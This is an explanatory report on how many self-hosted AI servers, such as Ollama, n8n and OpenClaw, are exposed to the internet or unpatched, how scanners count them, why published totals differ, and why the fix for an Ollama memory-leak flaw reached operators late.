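# Unpatched AI software exposed to the internet: how much there is, how fast it grows and why fixes arrive late

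## What counts as exposed, vulnerable and patched

Self-hosted AI software runs AI models or connects them to other programs, and a company or private person installs it on their own or a rented machine. The alternative is to use a model through a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which runs the machines and handles their security. People who host the software themselves gain control over data and cost, but they also have to decide who may connect, set up a login and install updates. Many skip some of these steps, which leaves servers that accept requests from anyone on the internet and often run versions with publicly known flaws.

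Security companies and academic researchers count such servers by scanning the internet. Censys, an American company that sells scans of public internet addresses and security tools, publishes a regular count. It found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026). Most other figures also come from firms that sell protection against the problem. These figures are still useful, but it is important to check exactly what each firm counted.

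### The layers of self-hosted AI software

*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tools into four groups: engines that do the computing, serving frameworks that turn a model into a service for other programs, user interfaces, and tools for developers. Its data are from April 2025, and it has no separate group for gateways or agents. Sorting the tools by what an intruder would find is more useful for judging risk.

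| Layer | What it does | Examples | What it typically holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Loads an AI model and answers requests to it | Ollama | Computing power, and the prompts people send |
| Gateway | Passes requests to several AI providers | LiteLLM | Keys to paid accounts with those providers |
| Workflow platform | Links models to databases, mail and other services | n8n, Langflow | Passwords and keys for every linked service |
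| Vector database | Stores documents as lists of numbers, so that a program can search them by meaning | Qdrant, Milvus | Company data |
| Agent | Carries out tasks for its user | OpenClaw | Permission to act: read files, send messages, run commands |
| MCP server | Offers tools or data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol | Many small programs | Whatever its tools can reach |

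Ray, which spreads computing jobs over a group of machines, sits underneath all this and holds a great deal of computing power.

Two exposed hosts each add one to a total, but they can differ enormously in what they put at risk. A stranger who reaches a bare model server can run up its owner's electricity bill. When the exposed software is higher in the stack, the damage spreads to other systems. One break-in at LiteLLM exposes the keys for every model provider behind the gateway, according to a preview of Censys's annual report (Censys, 2026). n8n poses a similar risk because it stores the credentials for the services it connects.

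### How an internet-wide scan works

Every public machine has an internet address, and every address has 65,535 numbered ports at which programs can listen. A scanner sends a short connection request, or probe, to an address and port and waits for a reply. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys* how their company, also called Censys, sends about 26.5 million probes a second. Censys checks roughly 200 ports daily across IPv4, the older and more common type of address. In the big cloud networks, where machines appear and disappear quickly, it checks 300 ports at least daily. A full sweep of all ports takes nine months. During that time, Censys uses statistical models to predict where else a service is likely to be.

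The same researchers measured what this misses by scanning a random 0.1% of all address and port combinations for a week in August 2024 and looking up the results in their own database. They estimate that Censys sees 98% of services on the ten busiest ports at any given time, but 62% across all ports. AI software often runs on unusual ports. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported that over a quarter of exposed Ollama instances were on non-standard ports in September 2025, some of them probably because their owners hoped to hide them.

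A larger gap arises because one address can serve hundreds of websites, and the visitor has to ask for the right one by name. Durumeric and colleagues report that most web services are reachable only this way. Censys collects names from public records of website certificates and similar sources, but it refreshes those entries at least monthly, whereas it refreshes plain addresses daily. A count of addresses can therefore miss a company's n8n server behind a shared front end, even though anyone who knows the server's name can open it. Scans can also miss servers on the newer IPv6 addresses, because there are far too many to try one by one.

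The next step is to identify the product, since an open port proves very little. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of home routers and similar equipment, counted an AI service as exposed only if the application gave a valid reply and there was evidence of an actual model. It confirmed one. Large surveys use less strict tests. Hou and colleagues listed identifying features for each product, such as its usual port, web page title, icon and the technical headers in its replies, and searched for matches.

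Loose matching can produce large overcounts. Durumeric and colleagues report that the search engine Shodan listed 216,000 systems as running CODESYS, an industrial control product, when only about 2,600 were. Shodan's rule matched two common English words on a certain port. Product names also change. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) records that the company's first count of OpenClaw, in January 2026, matched page titles that still carried the product's two earlier names.

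Some matches are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to imitate vulnerable software and record attacks. In *Ollama Drama*, Censys began with a one-day snapshot of 21,100 hosts that appeared to run Ollama. Over half were in a single Amazon network, and most of those offered 49 or more services at once, which no ordinary user would do. After Censys excluded every host with more than 45 services, about 10,600 remained. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and it would miss a honeypot that imitates only one product.

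Then the scanner reads the version, which some programs show on a public page and others only after login. Hinton reports that Censys could read it on 89% of exposed n8n servers. A percentage of vulnerable servers normally covers only those with a readable version, so it will mislead if owners who hide their version differ from the rest in how careful they are. Exploiting the flaw would show whether a server is vulnerable, but it would amount to an attack, and Durumeric and colleagues point out that internet scanners, unlike attackers, cannot run unsafe code against a stranger's machine.

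The last step is to compare the server's version with the range of affected versions in the maker's advisory, the public notice of a flaw. The comparison is simple, and errors come from the version numbers and advisories it relies on. Software distributors sometimes fix an old release without changing its version number, which makes a safe server look vulnerable. A vulnerable server can also look safe because nobody has published the flaw yet.

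Outdated records add further error to any count that relies on a search engine. Durumeric and colleagues checked whether services listed by five such engines still existed. They estimate that 92% of Censys's entries were accurate, against 20% for FOFA and 10% for ZoomEye, and that over a third of FOFA's entries were duplicates. The study comes from Censys, which competes with the other engines, but the test is simple and the paper sets out the method. FOFA's accuracy matters here because Hou and colleagues used it to find their servers. Censys says its own totals are too low because it deletes a service 72 hours after the first failed contact.

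### From exposed to compromised

These counts tend to treat different server states as one, as an imaginary example shows. In March, a developer at a small shipping firm rents a cloud machine and installs the newest release of a model server. At first, the server answers only programs on the same machine. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports that Ollama behaves this way until someone changes one setting. Hou and colleagues instead write that Ollama is public by default. Both studies report that it requires no login.

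A colleague wants to use the model from home, so the developer changes the setting. The server is now *exposed*, meaning that anyone on the internet can connect to it. Scanners, which attackers can also run, will soon find it. When Durumeric and colleagues put 100 decoy servers online in September 2024, the Censys scanner reached them after 12.3 hours on average.

Exposure can be intentional. Every public website is exposed, and a workflow platform may have to receive messages from outside. But the shipping firm's server also *lacks a login*, so anyone who finds it can list its models and run prompts at the firm's expense. No update will change that, because the software is working as designed. The firm already runs the newest release, so a count of vulnerable versions would leave its server out.

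Even a missing login is hard to confirm from outside. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 Ollama hosts in its filtered list, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may have been too slow to answer in time. A headline could use either number, although only the smaller one counts hosts that answered.

In April the maker publishes an advisory about a flaw in the release that the developer installed. The flaw lets strangers run commands on the machine. The server now counts as running a *vulnerable version*, although nobody has changed it. The flaw was there in March too, but few people, if any, knew about it.

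The server may be vulnerable without being *exploitable*. An attack would fail if the flaw were in an import function that the developer had switched off, or if another program in front of the server required a password before passing anything on. When the colleague switches the import function on in May, the first protection is lost. A scanner often cannot detect such protections. Hinton notes that some of the n8n flaws in Censys's count work only with particular settings, and Censys cautions that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised.

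In June an intruder uses the flaw to copy the keys stored on the machine and create a hidden account. The server is now *compromised*. In July the developer installs the fix. The next scan will record the server as patched, but the intruder still has working keys and the hidden account. Removing the intruder's access requires new keys and usually a rebuilt machine.

A server can also skip stages, since someone with a stolen password can take over one that requires a login and has no known flaw.

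### The life of a flaw

In the standard process, a researcher discovers a flaw and tells the maker privately. The maker writes a fix, releases it in a new version and publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions. An authorised organisation assigns the flaw a CVE, an identifier such as CVE-2026-7482, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The flaw also receives a CVSS score from 0 to 10, where 9.0 or higher counts as critical. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do. It does not predict whether attacks will happen or account for the settings on a particular server.

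The next event is the first observed attack. The time between public disclosure and that attack is called the time to exploit. Once the US cybersecurity agency CISA has evidence of attacks, it can add the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (the KEV catalog). The last step is for operators to install the fix, which some do within hours and others never do. This delay is called the patching gap. The term also refers to the share of hosts that still lack the fix on a given date.

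How vulnerable a product looks depends on whether it is judged by CVEs, CVSS scores or KEV listings. The workflow platform Langflow had 18 CVEs between 2024 and 2026, according to Censys. Fourteen had a CVSS score above 8.0, and four were in the KEV catalog. Attackers are known to have exploited those four. The others may also have been exploited, since absence from the catalog means only that CISA has not listed an attack.

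Real flaws often don't follow the standard disclosure process. Attackers may find a flaw first and exploit it before a fix exists. A maker may dispute that a behaviour is a flaw, as Ray's did. Open-source projects write their fixes in public, so a skilled reader can compare the old and new code and work out the flaw before any advisory exists.

A serious 2026 flaw in Ollama shows why operators may not install a fix that comes out before the flaw is disclosed. CVE-2026-7482 lets a stranger read parts of the server's memory, which may contain keys and other people's conversations. Ollama released the fix on 25 February, but the release notes did not mark it as a security update (NewMaxx, 2026). A third party assigned the CVE on 28 April, and the security company Cyera disclosed the flaw publicly on 5 May. In the 69 days between the fix and the disclosure, operators had no particular reason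 to update. Anyone who checked versions against published advisories in March would have found nothing wrong with the old release.

The episode also makes "late" ambiguous. An operator who updated on 6 May did so 70 days after the fix was released and one day after the flaw was disclosed. The first figure shows how long the server was at risk, while the second is a fairer test of the operator. "Patched" always refers to a particular flaw, so a server that is up to date against one advisory can fall behind with the next.

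### Snapshot and cumulative counts

Two accurate counts of the same software can differ several times over because one covers a day and the other a year. Suppose ten servers run a program continuously. Eight have fixed addresses, and two are in homes where the internet provider assigns each server a new address every day. A scan on any day finds ten hosts, which is the snapshot count. A researcher who collects every address over 30 days finds the eight fixed ones plus 60 from the two homes, for a cumulative count of 68. That count would keep rising as long as the researcher kept scanning, even if nobody installed the program on another server.

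Researchers who study networks of hijacked computers have known about this problem for years. In *How Dynamic is the ISPs Address Space?*, Moura, Gañán and colleagues (2015) warn that address counts tend to overstate the number of machines, sometimes tenfold. Böck, Levin and colleagues call the overestimates drastic in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*. No standard correction exists for AI servers, and Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge that they have no validated way to track a device when its address changes.

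Servers change addresses, but many also exist only briefly, such as when someone tries out a model for an afternoon and then deletes the machine. The Ollama study by SentinelLABS, carried out with Censys, recorded 175,108 different hosts over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared exactly once. The study made 7.23 million observations, or about 25,000 a day. Each host seen on a given day accounts for at least one observation, so the average daily snapshot contained at most about 25,000 hosts, a seventh of the total. The total is more useful for estimating how many people have ever left such a server open, but an attacker on a given day would find something closer to the daily figure.

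Counts also depend on the unit, since one machine can run several programs. According to a Censys statement in Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026), the 12,520 servers were on 8,758 addresses. Comparing a server count from one year with an address count from another would show growth or decline of more than a quarter even if nothing had changed. Comparing a cumulative count with an older snapshot produces the same kind of error on a larger scale.

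## The Censys count and its rivals

Censys released its fifth annual State of the Internet report on 14 October 2026. Its figures on AI software are the best available measure of growth because they compare two snapshots from the same scanner. *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of internet addresses exposing AI-related software rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The count covers 44 products, and an address that runs several of them counts once.

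Two products make up most of the July total. Censys found the workflow platform n8n on 113,926 hosts. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it also found more than 54,000 exposed control panels for the AI agent OpenClaw. If few hosts run both, the other 42 products account for about 100,000 addresses. The label "AI" also fits n8n only loosely. Hinton notes that it began as a general automation platform and only later marketed itself for AI. The total would still include a company that uses n8n only to copy orders into a spreadsheet.

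Pogorelec, Sabin and Hinton all describe the same report, so their agreement does not confirm its figures. Censys also has a commercial interest in the figures. In a press release, Censys (2026) linked its record growth in the first half of the year to AI-driven demand.

### Why the July preview was higher

In July, Censys had published a preview that counted about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and more than 294,000 nine months later, for 43 tools. The final report covers one more tool but counts about a tenth fewer addresses at both dates. Censys probably changed its counting rules and applied the new ones to both dates, since servers going offline over the summer would not have lowered the figure for the previous October.

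Censys made a similar change to its count of industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power stations and waterworks. The preview put these at 138,000 in early 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). On 27 August, Censys removed some that it concluded were probably not real devices, lowering the count to 134,000. Removing decoys and false matches is also a likely explanation for the lower AI totals, but Censys has not confirmed this.

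The revision changed the AI total more than its growth rate, which was 61% in the preview and 63% in the final report. The revision also counts in Censys's favour, since a company that only wanted a large number could have kept the July figure.

### How fast the total is growing

Growth of 63% in nine months is about 5.6% a month, compounded. At that rate, the total would double in about 13 months. This assumes steady growth, but two snapshots are not enough to tell whether growth was steady.

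OpenClaw's history suggests it was not. Nobody could have exposed an OpenClaw control panel in October 2025, because the first release with one came out on 5 January 2026. Pogorelec reports that Censys saw two panels six days later and 85,478 on 7 April. By July, about 54,000 remained.

The total for all products rose by 103,827 between October and July, so OpenClaw accounts for about half of the increase. Without it, the July total would be about 214,000, up 30% in nine months. At that rate, about 3% a month, the total would take almost two years to double.

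Growth without OpenClaw was at least 30%. Some OpenClaw hosts probably also run n8n or another counted product, and their addresses would stay in the total if Censys dropped OpenClaw from its list. If a fifth of OpenClaw hosts run another counted product, the growth figure would be 37%. n8n's count for October 2025 would show how much of the remaining growth came from the other 42 products.

The 63% rate measures how much more an attacker can reach, so it should include OpenClaw. The 30% rate is a better guide to how quickly established products are spreading. Neither is a good basis for a forecast, because OpenClaw alone lost more than a third of its exposed hosts in three months, and next year's total may depend on a product that does not exist yet.

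Some older products did grow quickly. In its preview, Censys reported nine-month growth of 169% for Langflow and 97% for LiteLLM. Both figures are based on the counts before the revision, and a small product can almost triple without adding much to the total.

### The comparison with industrial systems

Wider scanning is unlikely to explain the growth in Censys's count of AI software. If the company's scanner had become better at reaching hosts, its count of industrial systems should have jumped too. That count rose only 4%, from about 129,000 to 134,000, over a period Pogorelec gives as two and a half years. Better rules for recognising AI products could still explain part of the growth, since they would not affect the industrial count.

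The comparison is much weaker evidence that owners of AI software are unusually careless. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), Censys's post about the industrial findings, describes controllers in substations, pump houses and remote well sites, many of them online through a mobile network. Such sites take far longer to build than a workflow platform, which a developer with an AI coding assistant can put online in an afternoon, often with permissive settings, as Hinton reports from Censys's findings. The number of industrial controllers online would therefore grow slowly even if their owners took no care at all. A closer comparison would be ordinary server software such as Jenkins, which developers use to build and test programs.

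The industrial revision also shows how much false matches can distort growth figures. It left the 2024 figure at about 129,000 but removed 4,000 hosts from the 2026 figure, which cut the increase from 7% to 4%. Almost half of the apparent growth had come from hosts that were probably not real devices. Counts of AI software could have the same problem, because researchers tend to set up decoys of whatever attackers are interested in at the time, as they apparently did with Ollama.

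### Three rival totals

Hou and colleagues used the search engine FOFA and published a larger total for an earlier date. Intruder, a security company, produced a much larger one by scanning servers with AI-sounding names, work its engineer describes in Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports a far smaller number from Mysterium VPN, which sells software for private internet connections.

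| Counter | Date | Total | What it counted | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 320,102 | FOFA entries for 15 products | None evident; they work at a university |
| Censys | October 2025 | 164,088 | Addresses with at least one listed AI product | Sells scan data and security tools |
| Intruder | 2026 | About 1 million | Services of any kind on hosts with AI-sounding names | Sells monitoring of exposed systems |
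| Censys | July 2026 | 267,915 | Addresses with at least one of 44 products | As above |
| Mysterium VPN | September 2026 | 36,769 | AI "endpoints", meaning places where a program accepts requests | Sells VPN subscriptions |

These totals can't be read as a trend because they come from searches for different things in different places. Joining them would give the false impression that exposure halved in six months, grew sixfold, and then fell by 96% by September 2026.

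#### Hou and colleagues

The figure of 320,102 is the sum of 15 product counts. People often install Open WebUI, a chat page, alongside Ollama. If a machine exposes both, the sum includes it twice, whereas Censys would count it once. The sum also includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a tool that programmers often use for work unrelated to language models. Another 6,206 entries, all under a single web domain, led to two addresses, so a count of addresses would record only two hosts. Hou and colleagues think that such clusters come from ready-made installation packages.

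The product lists hardly match either. Ollama makes up almost half of the survey's total. n8n and OpenClaw, which together make up over 60% of Censys's July total, are not among the survey's 15 products.

The researchers also tested how many services would answer requests sent without logging in. For most products they drew a random sample, usually of between 320 and 385 services. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 answered, compared with only 2 of 381 for Open WebUI and 5 of 380 for Jan, another chat program. Scaling these rates up to the full list gives an estimated 133,000 or so services that would have answered, 94% of them Ollama.

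A service may not respond because it requires a login, has gone offline, or was never the product in question. Hou and colleagues attribute the lack of response mostly to stricter protection. For Jan, misidentification seems at least as likely, because the survey recognised it partly by the word "Jan" in a page title, and Jan is also a common first name. The researchers checked some matches by hand but do not give an error rate for each product.

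The high response rate for Ollama suggests that most of the survey's Ollama entries were live, despite FOFA's poor record for accuracy. But the survey found 155,423 of them, seven times the number of hosts in Censys's unfiltered snapshot five months later. Decoys may explain part of the gap. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the survey's entries across all products, and an Amazon network also held most of the suspected decoys in Censys's scan.

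#### Intruder

Intruder searched public records of website certificates for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or referred to a popular AI tool, and found about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. An ordinary web server would count if its name matched, so the 1 million is the number of places where Intruder looked for AI software. Marr nevertheless presents it as "1 million exposed AI targets".

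The counts for individual products are far smaller. Intruder found over 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, 5,200 running Ollama, 2,650 running Flowise (a tool for building AI agents) and 300 running Langflow. Together these come to about 20,000, or 2% of the million. The true share of AI software is higher because Marr gives no count for n8n and several smaller tools.

Searching by name can find servers behind shared addresses that an address scan misses. It overlooks any server whose name doesn't indicate what software it runs, and Marr acknowledges that the sample includes only some of the servers that exist.

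Marr also wrongly treats two unrelated counts as a trend. When Intruder sent a greeting to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, 31% answered without requiring a login. Marr compares this with 18% in a September 2025 study by the network equipment maker Cisco and concludes that the problem is growing. But Intruder found its servers by name and sent the greeting only to those that listed a model. Unless Cisco chose its servers the same way, the difference may come entirely from the selection.

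#### Mysterium VPN

Mysterium's 36,769 endpoints are about a seventh of Censys's July total. Paganini reports that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a password check that the web server makes before it sends a page. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because many programs display their own login page instead, and a test for HTTP authentication can miss it. Mysterium benefits from worry about insecure connections, so a low figure is convenient for it to advertise.

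### What a scan from outside misses

These counts leave out software that can't be reached from the internet. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, can see some of this software because customers give it access to their cloud accounts. Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of these accounts. At least 81% used AI services that a provider manages, and 90% ran self-hosted AI software.

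Wiz's figures for MCP servers are the most useful for checking a scan. At least 80% of the environments contained an MCP server, but only 5% exposed one to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). An outside scan would therefore miss the software in about 15 of every 16 environments that contain it.

Software behind a company's defences is safer but still needs patches, because an intruder who gets into the network another way, such as with a stolen password, can attack it. The backlog of unpatched AI software is probably much larger than internet scans show, although Wiz's exposure figures do not show how many of the servers hidden from scans run old versions.

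The one-in-16 ratio may not apply more widely. Wiz's customers pay for cloud security and may be more careful than most. The sample leaves out home computers and many small rented servers, where people also run Ollama and OpenClaw. n8n often has to receive messages from other services, so its owners have more reason to expose it than the owner of an MCP server does. Each environment also counts once, whether it contains one server or 500.

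"Self-hosted AI software" is also a broad category. In *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), Wiz found evidence of self-hosted models in at least 63% of organisations, well below the 90% for self-hosted software of any kind. Wiz sells products that find and protect such software, so it benefits commercially from widespread adoption.

### Is exposure growing faster than use?

The rise in exposed software may simply reflect the rise in use. If twice as many people install a program and the same share leave it open to the internet, the number of exposed hosts doubles without anyone becoming less careful.

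The Censys figures don't include the total number of copies in use, so they can't show whether the exposed share is rising or falling. Suppose that a million copies of the 44 products were running in October 2025, each at its own address. By Censys's count, 16% of them would have been exposed. If two million were running in July 2026, the exposed share would have fallen to 13%, and owners would on average have become more careful. If only 1.2 million were running, the share would have risen to 22%. The share would have stayed the same if use had grown by 63%, as exposure did.

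To settle the matter, someone would have to count the running installations of each product at both dates, including those that can't be reached from the internet. For example, Wiz could record how many copies of n8n its customers run and how many of those are open to the internet. Developers whose software checks for updates could estimate the number of active copies beyond Wiz's customers, though owners can often turn those checks off. Download counts are a poor substitute because automated systems may download the same program many times a day.

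Wiz's published adoption figures do not settle the question. In *Key Takeaways from the 2025 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2025), Wiz put the share of organisations using managed AI services at 74%, up from 70% a year earlier, and the 2026 figure is 81%. That growth is much slower than 63% in nine months, but it covers services run by providers, which Censys does not count. For self-hosted software, the share is 90%, which leaves little room for growth and would not change if a company went from one installation to 50.

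Asking the companies would not work well either. In a 2025 survey that Wiz cites, 87% of respondents said they used AI services, but 25% lacked a clear view of which ones were running. Censys's chief executive, Zakir Durumeric, told Sabin that companies already struggled to keep track of their software before employees began building their own AI applications.

Growth in use probably explains much of the increase, and certainly explains the first OpenClaw hosts, because the program had not existed before. The cause matters more for choosing a response than for judging the danger. An attacker who can break into a certain version of n8n gains from every additional exposed copy, whether or not the average owner has become more careful. If use is driving the growth, safer default settings would help most, because they would protect new users from the start. Warnings would do more good if existing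 owners are exposing more of their servers.

OpenClaw's count fell by about 31,000 exposed panels between April and July. Their owners may have put them behind a login or a private network, or lost interest and switched the software off. A count of running copies would show which was more common.

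## Ollama: model servers without a login

Ollama is a free program that downloads AI models and runs them on the owner's hardware. The owner picks a model, such as Llama or Qwen, and can then chat with it or connect other software, such as a coding assistant. By May 2026, Ollama's package for Docker, a popular tool for installing server software, had over 100 million downloads, according to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026).

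Other programs control Ollama through an API, a set of commands they can send over a network. These commands can run, download, create or delete a model, and none of them requires a password. This does little harm as long as only programs on the same machine can send commands, which is the usual setting when Ollama is first installed.

### One setting opens the server

By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, an address reachable only from the same computer. To use the model from another machine, the owner changes the OLLAMA_HOST setting, usually to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept connections from every network the computer is on. Behind a home router, often only the household can then connect, but on a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can. The owner may never notice the difference, because the model works the same way in both cases.

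Many of these owners are following instructions. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) notes that Ollama's documentation gives 0.0.0.0 as the setting for serving several users. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, but SentinelLABS and OSV's *CVE-2026-7482*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, contradict this. Docker probably explains the disagreement. A server inside a Docker container must accept connections from outside the container to be useful, so Ollama's Docker package comes with the open setting.

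Users have been asking for a built-in login since October 2023, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) by LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed systems. In September 2024, Ollama's founder turned down working code for a password check and suggested using a proxy, a separate program that can check passwords before it passes requests to the server. The founder later explained that login setups vary widely, so Ollama would focus on its API and leave access control to such programs. Contributors offered more login code in early 2025, but the maintainers rejected it or let it stall.

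LeakIX's count of 12,269 open servers shows that thousands of owners don't set up a proxy, which LeakIX calls negligence. The count doesn't support LeakIX's claim that nobody sets one up, because it would leave out servers behind a proxy. A built-in login would probably help many of these owners. In the test by Hou and colleagues, most Ollama services answered requests sent without a login, whereas Open WebUI, which has its own login, almost never did.

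The maintainers' objection is weaker against a simpler safeguard. Redis, a widely used database, had the same problem and in 2016 added a protected mode that refuses outside connections unless the owner allows them. Ollama could likewise refuse outside connections that lack a password, without having to support every kind of login. The change would break some existing setups, including private networks whose owners have good reason not to use a password.

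LeakIX also warns that Ollama could suffer the same attacks as MongoDB, a database that once had no login by default. In January 2017, attackers wiped over 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. Ollama servers are a less attractive target for ransom, since most hold public models that the owner can download again. The exceptions are servers that hold a company's own trained version of a model, which a stranger could copy or delete.

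Deletion is possible because the API allows changes as well as reads. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), a post in the newsletter Insecure Stack, reports that a delete command worked without a password in a test on the author's own server. A stranger could also fill the disk with downloads or create a model with hidden instructions. The security company Tenable rates an Ollama server without a login at 10.0, the highest possible CVSS score.

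### Reconciling the counts

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to 175,000. The lowest is from Cisco, whose researchers built a detection tool on the search engine Shodan and found just over 1,100 servers in September 2025, about 20% of them with models that strangers could use. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* puts Cisco's count at exactly 1,139 and reports over 25,000 servers on Shodan in April 2026.

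*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study from the Technical University of Denmark, cites nearly 20,000 servers on Shodan around September 2026. It also cites *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), in which Xu, Li and colleagues counted 152,137 different endpoints over 362 days.

| Source | Date | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 | Entries in the search engine FOFA |
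| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Servers found by a Shodan-based tool |
| Censys | September 2025 | 21,100 | Hosts on one day, decoys included |
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600 | The same hosts without suspected decoys |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | 175,108 | Different hosts seen at any time |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers open without a login |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Shodan results |
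| Elzer and colleagues | About September 2026 | Nearly 20,000 | Shodan results |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days | 152,137 | Different endpoints seen at any time |

The totals from SentinelLABS and from Xu and colleagues are cumulative, so they do not conflict with snapshots of 10,000 to 25,000 hosts. Xu and colleagues found fewer hosts than SentinelLABS over a longer period, which points to a difference in method and is not evidence that exposure fell.

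Most of the snapshots count either 20,000 to 25,000 servers or 10,000 to 12,000. The higher counts include everything that looks like Ollama in a scan, while the lower ones exclude either suspected decoys or servers that require a login. On a given day, there are probably between 10,000 and 20,000 real Ollama servers that anyone can reach.

The FOFA figure doesn't fit either group. Decoys may have inflated it more than the other counts, because a single decoy imitating Ollama on several ports could produce several FOFA entries.

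#### The "22-fold rise"

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares the 1,139 Ollama servers Cisco found with the 25,000 on Shodan seven months later and reports a 22-fold increase. The author acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this could explain such a large increase.

Cisco's incomplete count could account for nearly all of the apparent rise to 25,000 servers. Censys's counts for the same month suggest that Cisco had found about a tenth of the servers online, or fewer. Measured from Censys's unfiltered count of 21,100, the rise is about 18%, and even that figure compares results from two different scanners.

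The post reports using the same Shodan query as Cisco. But Cisco describes a tool that uses Shodan as a starting point, so 1,139 may be the number of servers the tool had processed, and Shodan's index may have held many more.

Elzer and colleagues used the same Shodan search as the April post, so these two figures are the best available for comparison. The number of servers found fell by about a fifth between April and September 2026. Owners may have closed their servers, or Shodan may have removed decoys from its results. Either way, the snapshots show no sign of explosive growth in exposed Ollama servers since late 2025.

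### What 293 days of scanning showed

SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 of them appeared more than 100 times each, and this core produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. Hosts in the core averaged roughly 240 observations each. If the scanner recorded a host about once a day, a typical member of the core was online five days out of six. Attackers would find the most useful targets among some 5,000 capable hosts in the core with an average uptime of 87%.

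Some of the core may be decoys, which researchers tend to leave running permanently. Censys suspected that about half the hosts in its September 2025 snapshot were decoys, and the SentinelLABS study doesn't describe removing them. But most of the hosts Censys suspected were at Amazon, whereas SentinelLABS found high persistence among smaller cloud companies. The core probably contains thousands of real servers, but 23,000 is best read as an upper estimate.

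It is also unclear how many of the servers are in people's homes. SentinelLABS classed 56% of hosts as being on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under a different classification, home and telecom networks made up 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. Home IP addresses change often, so a cumulative count exaggerates their share. LeakIX concludes from its snapshot that the servers aren't hobbyists' home computers, but the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of the servers it found.

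These servers are easier to get fixed when they run in a cloud than in a home, because a cloud company can contact its customer or switch off the machine, while outsiders can do little about a home computer. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

#### Tool use

Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk it found. Tool calling lets a model issue requests for actions, such as reading a file or looking something up online, as well as write text. SentinelLABS says such hosts can execute code and reach other systems.

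This overstates what the figure measures. With Ollama, the model only writes a request to use a tool, and a separate program controls whether the tool runs. A stranger who connects directly normally supplies the list of tools and receives the model's request, so no tool runs on the owner's machine. The 48% therefore mainly shows the share of owners who had downloaded a model that supports tools, as most popular recent ones do.

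An open Ollama server is dangerous when its owner has put an agent or a document search behind the same public address. SentinelLABS saw some combinations of models that would suit document search, but it did not count the hosts that gave strangers access to private files.

SentinelLABS also warns that the hosts are too alike. The same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, led every ranking, and 48% of hosts used the same compression format. A flaw in how models in that format process text could affect all of those hosts at once. A flaw in Ollama itself is a more direct threat, because every host in the study runs it.

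### A security fix without a warning

Ollama fixed CVE-2026-7482, a flaw that leaks the contents of a server's memory, over two months before its public disclosure. Cyera, which sells data security products, found the flaw and named it Bleeding Llama. It has a CVSS score of 9.1 and affects every release before 0.17.1. When Ollama converts a model file to another format, it doesn't check the data size given in the file. If that size is larger than the actual data, Ollama reads past the end of the data and copies adjacent memory into the new model. The attacker can then have the server send that model elsewhere.

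The leaked memory can contain keys, other users' questions and the hidden instructions that operators give their models. At a company that uses Ollama as a shared assistant, employees' questions may include source code or customer contracts. The attack needs no password if the server has no login. Because it only reads memory, a server may keep working normally after its keys have leaked, so owners of exposed servers should replace their keys as well as install the fix.

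Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February. On 25 February, Ollama replied with a proposed fix and asked the researcher to apply for a CVE independently. The researcher warned the next day that users would not know the update was urgent unless Ollama marked it as a security fix. The researcher suggested GitHub's own system for publishing security notices as a faster route.

By then the fix had already been released. NewMaxx dates release 0.17.1 to 25 February, and a download page, HagiCode's *ollama* (2026), shows that 0.17.4 followed on 27 February. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, an update request in a US military software repository, reproduces Ollama's release notes. The entry for 0.17.1 does not mention security in any of its six listed changes, which include support for a new model type and lower memory use on Apple computers.

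Getting a CVE number took much longer. Cyera applied on 2 March to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE system, and still had no number eight weeks later. It then asked Echo, a company that can assign CVEs, which assigned one within two days, on 28 April. Cyera's timeline is not fully reliable, since it includes an entry for 29 February 2026, a date that does not exist. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), shows that the CVE was published on 4 May, 68 days after the fix.

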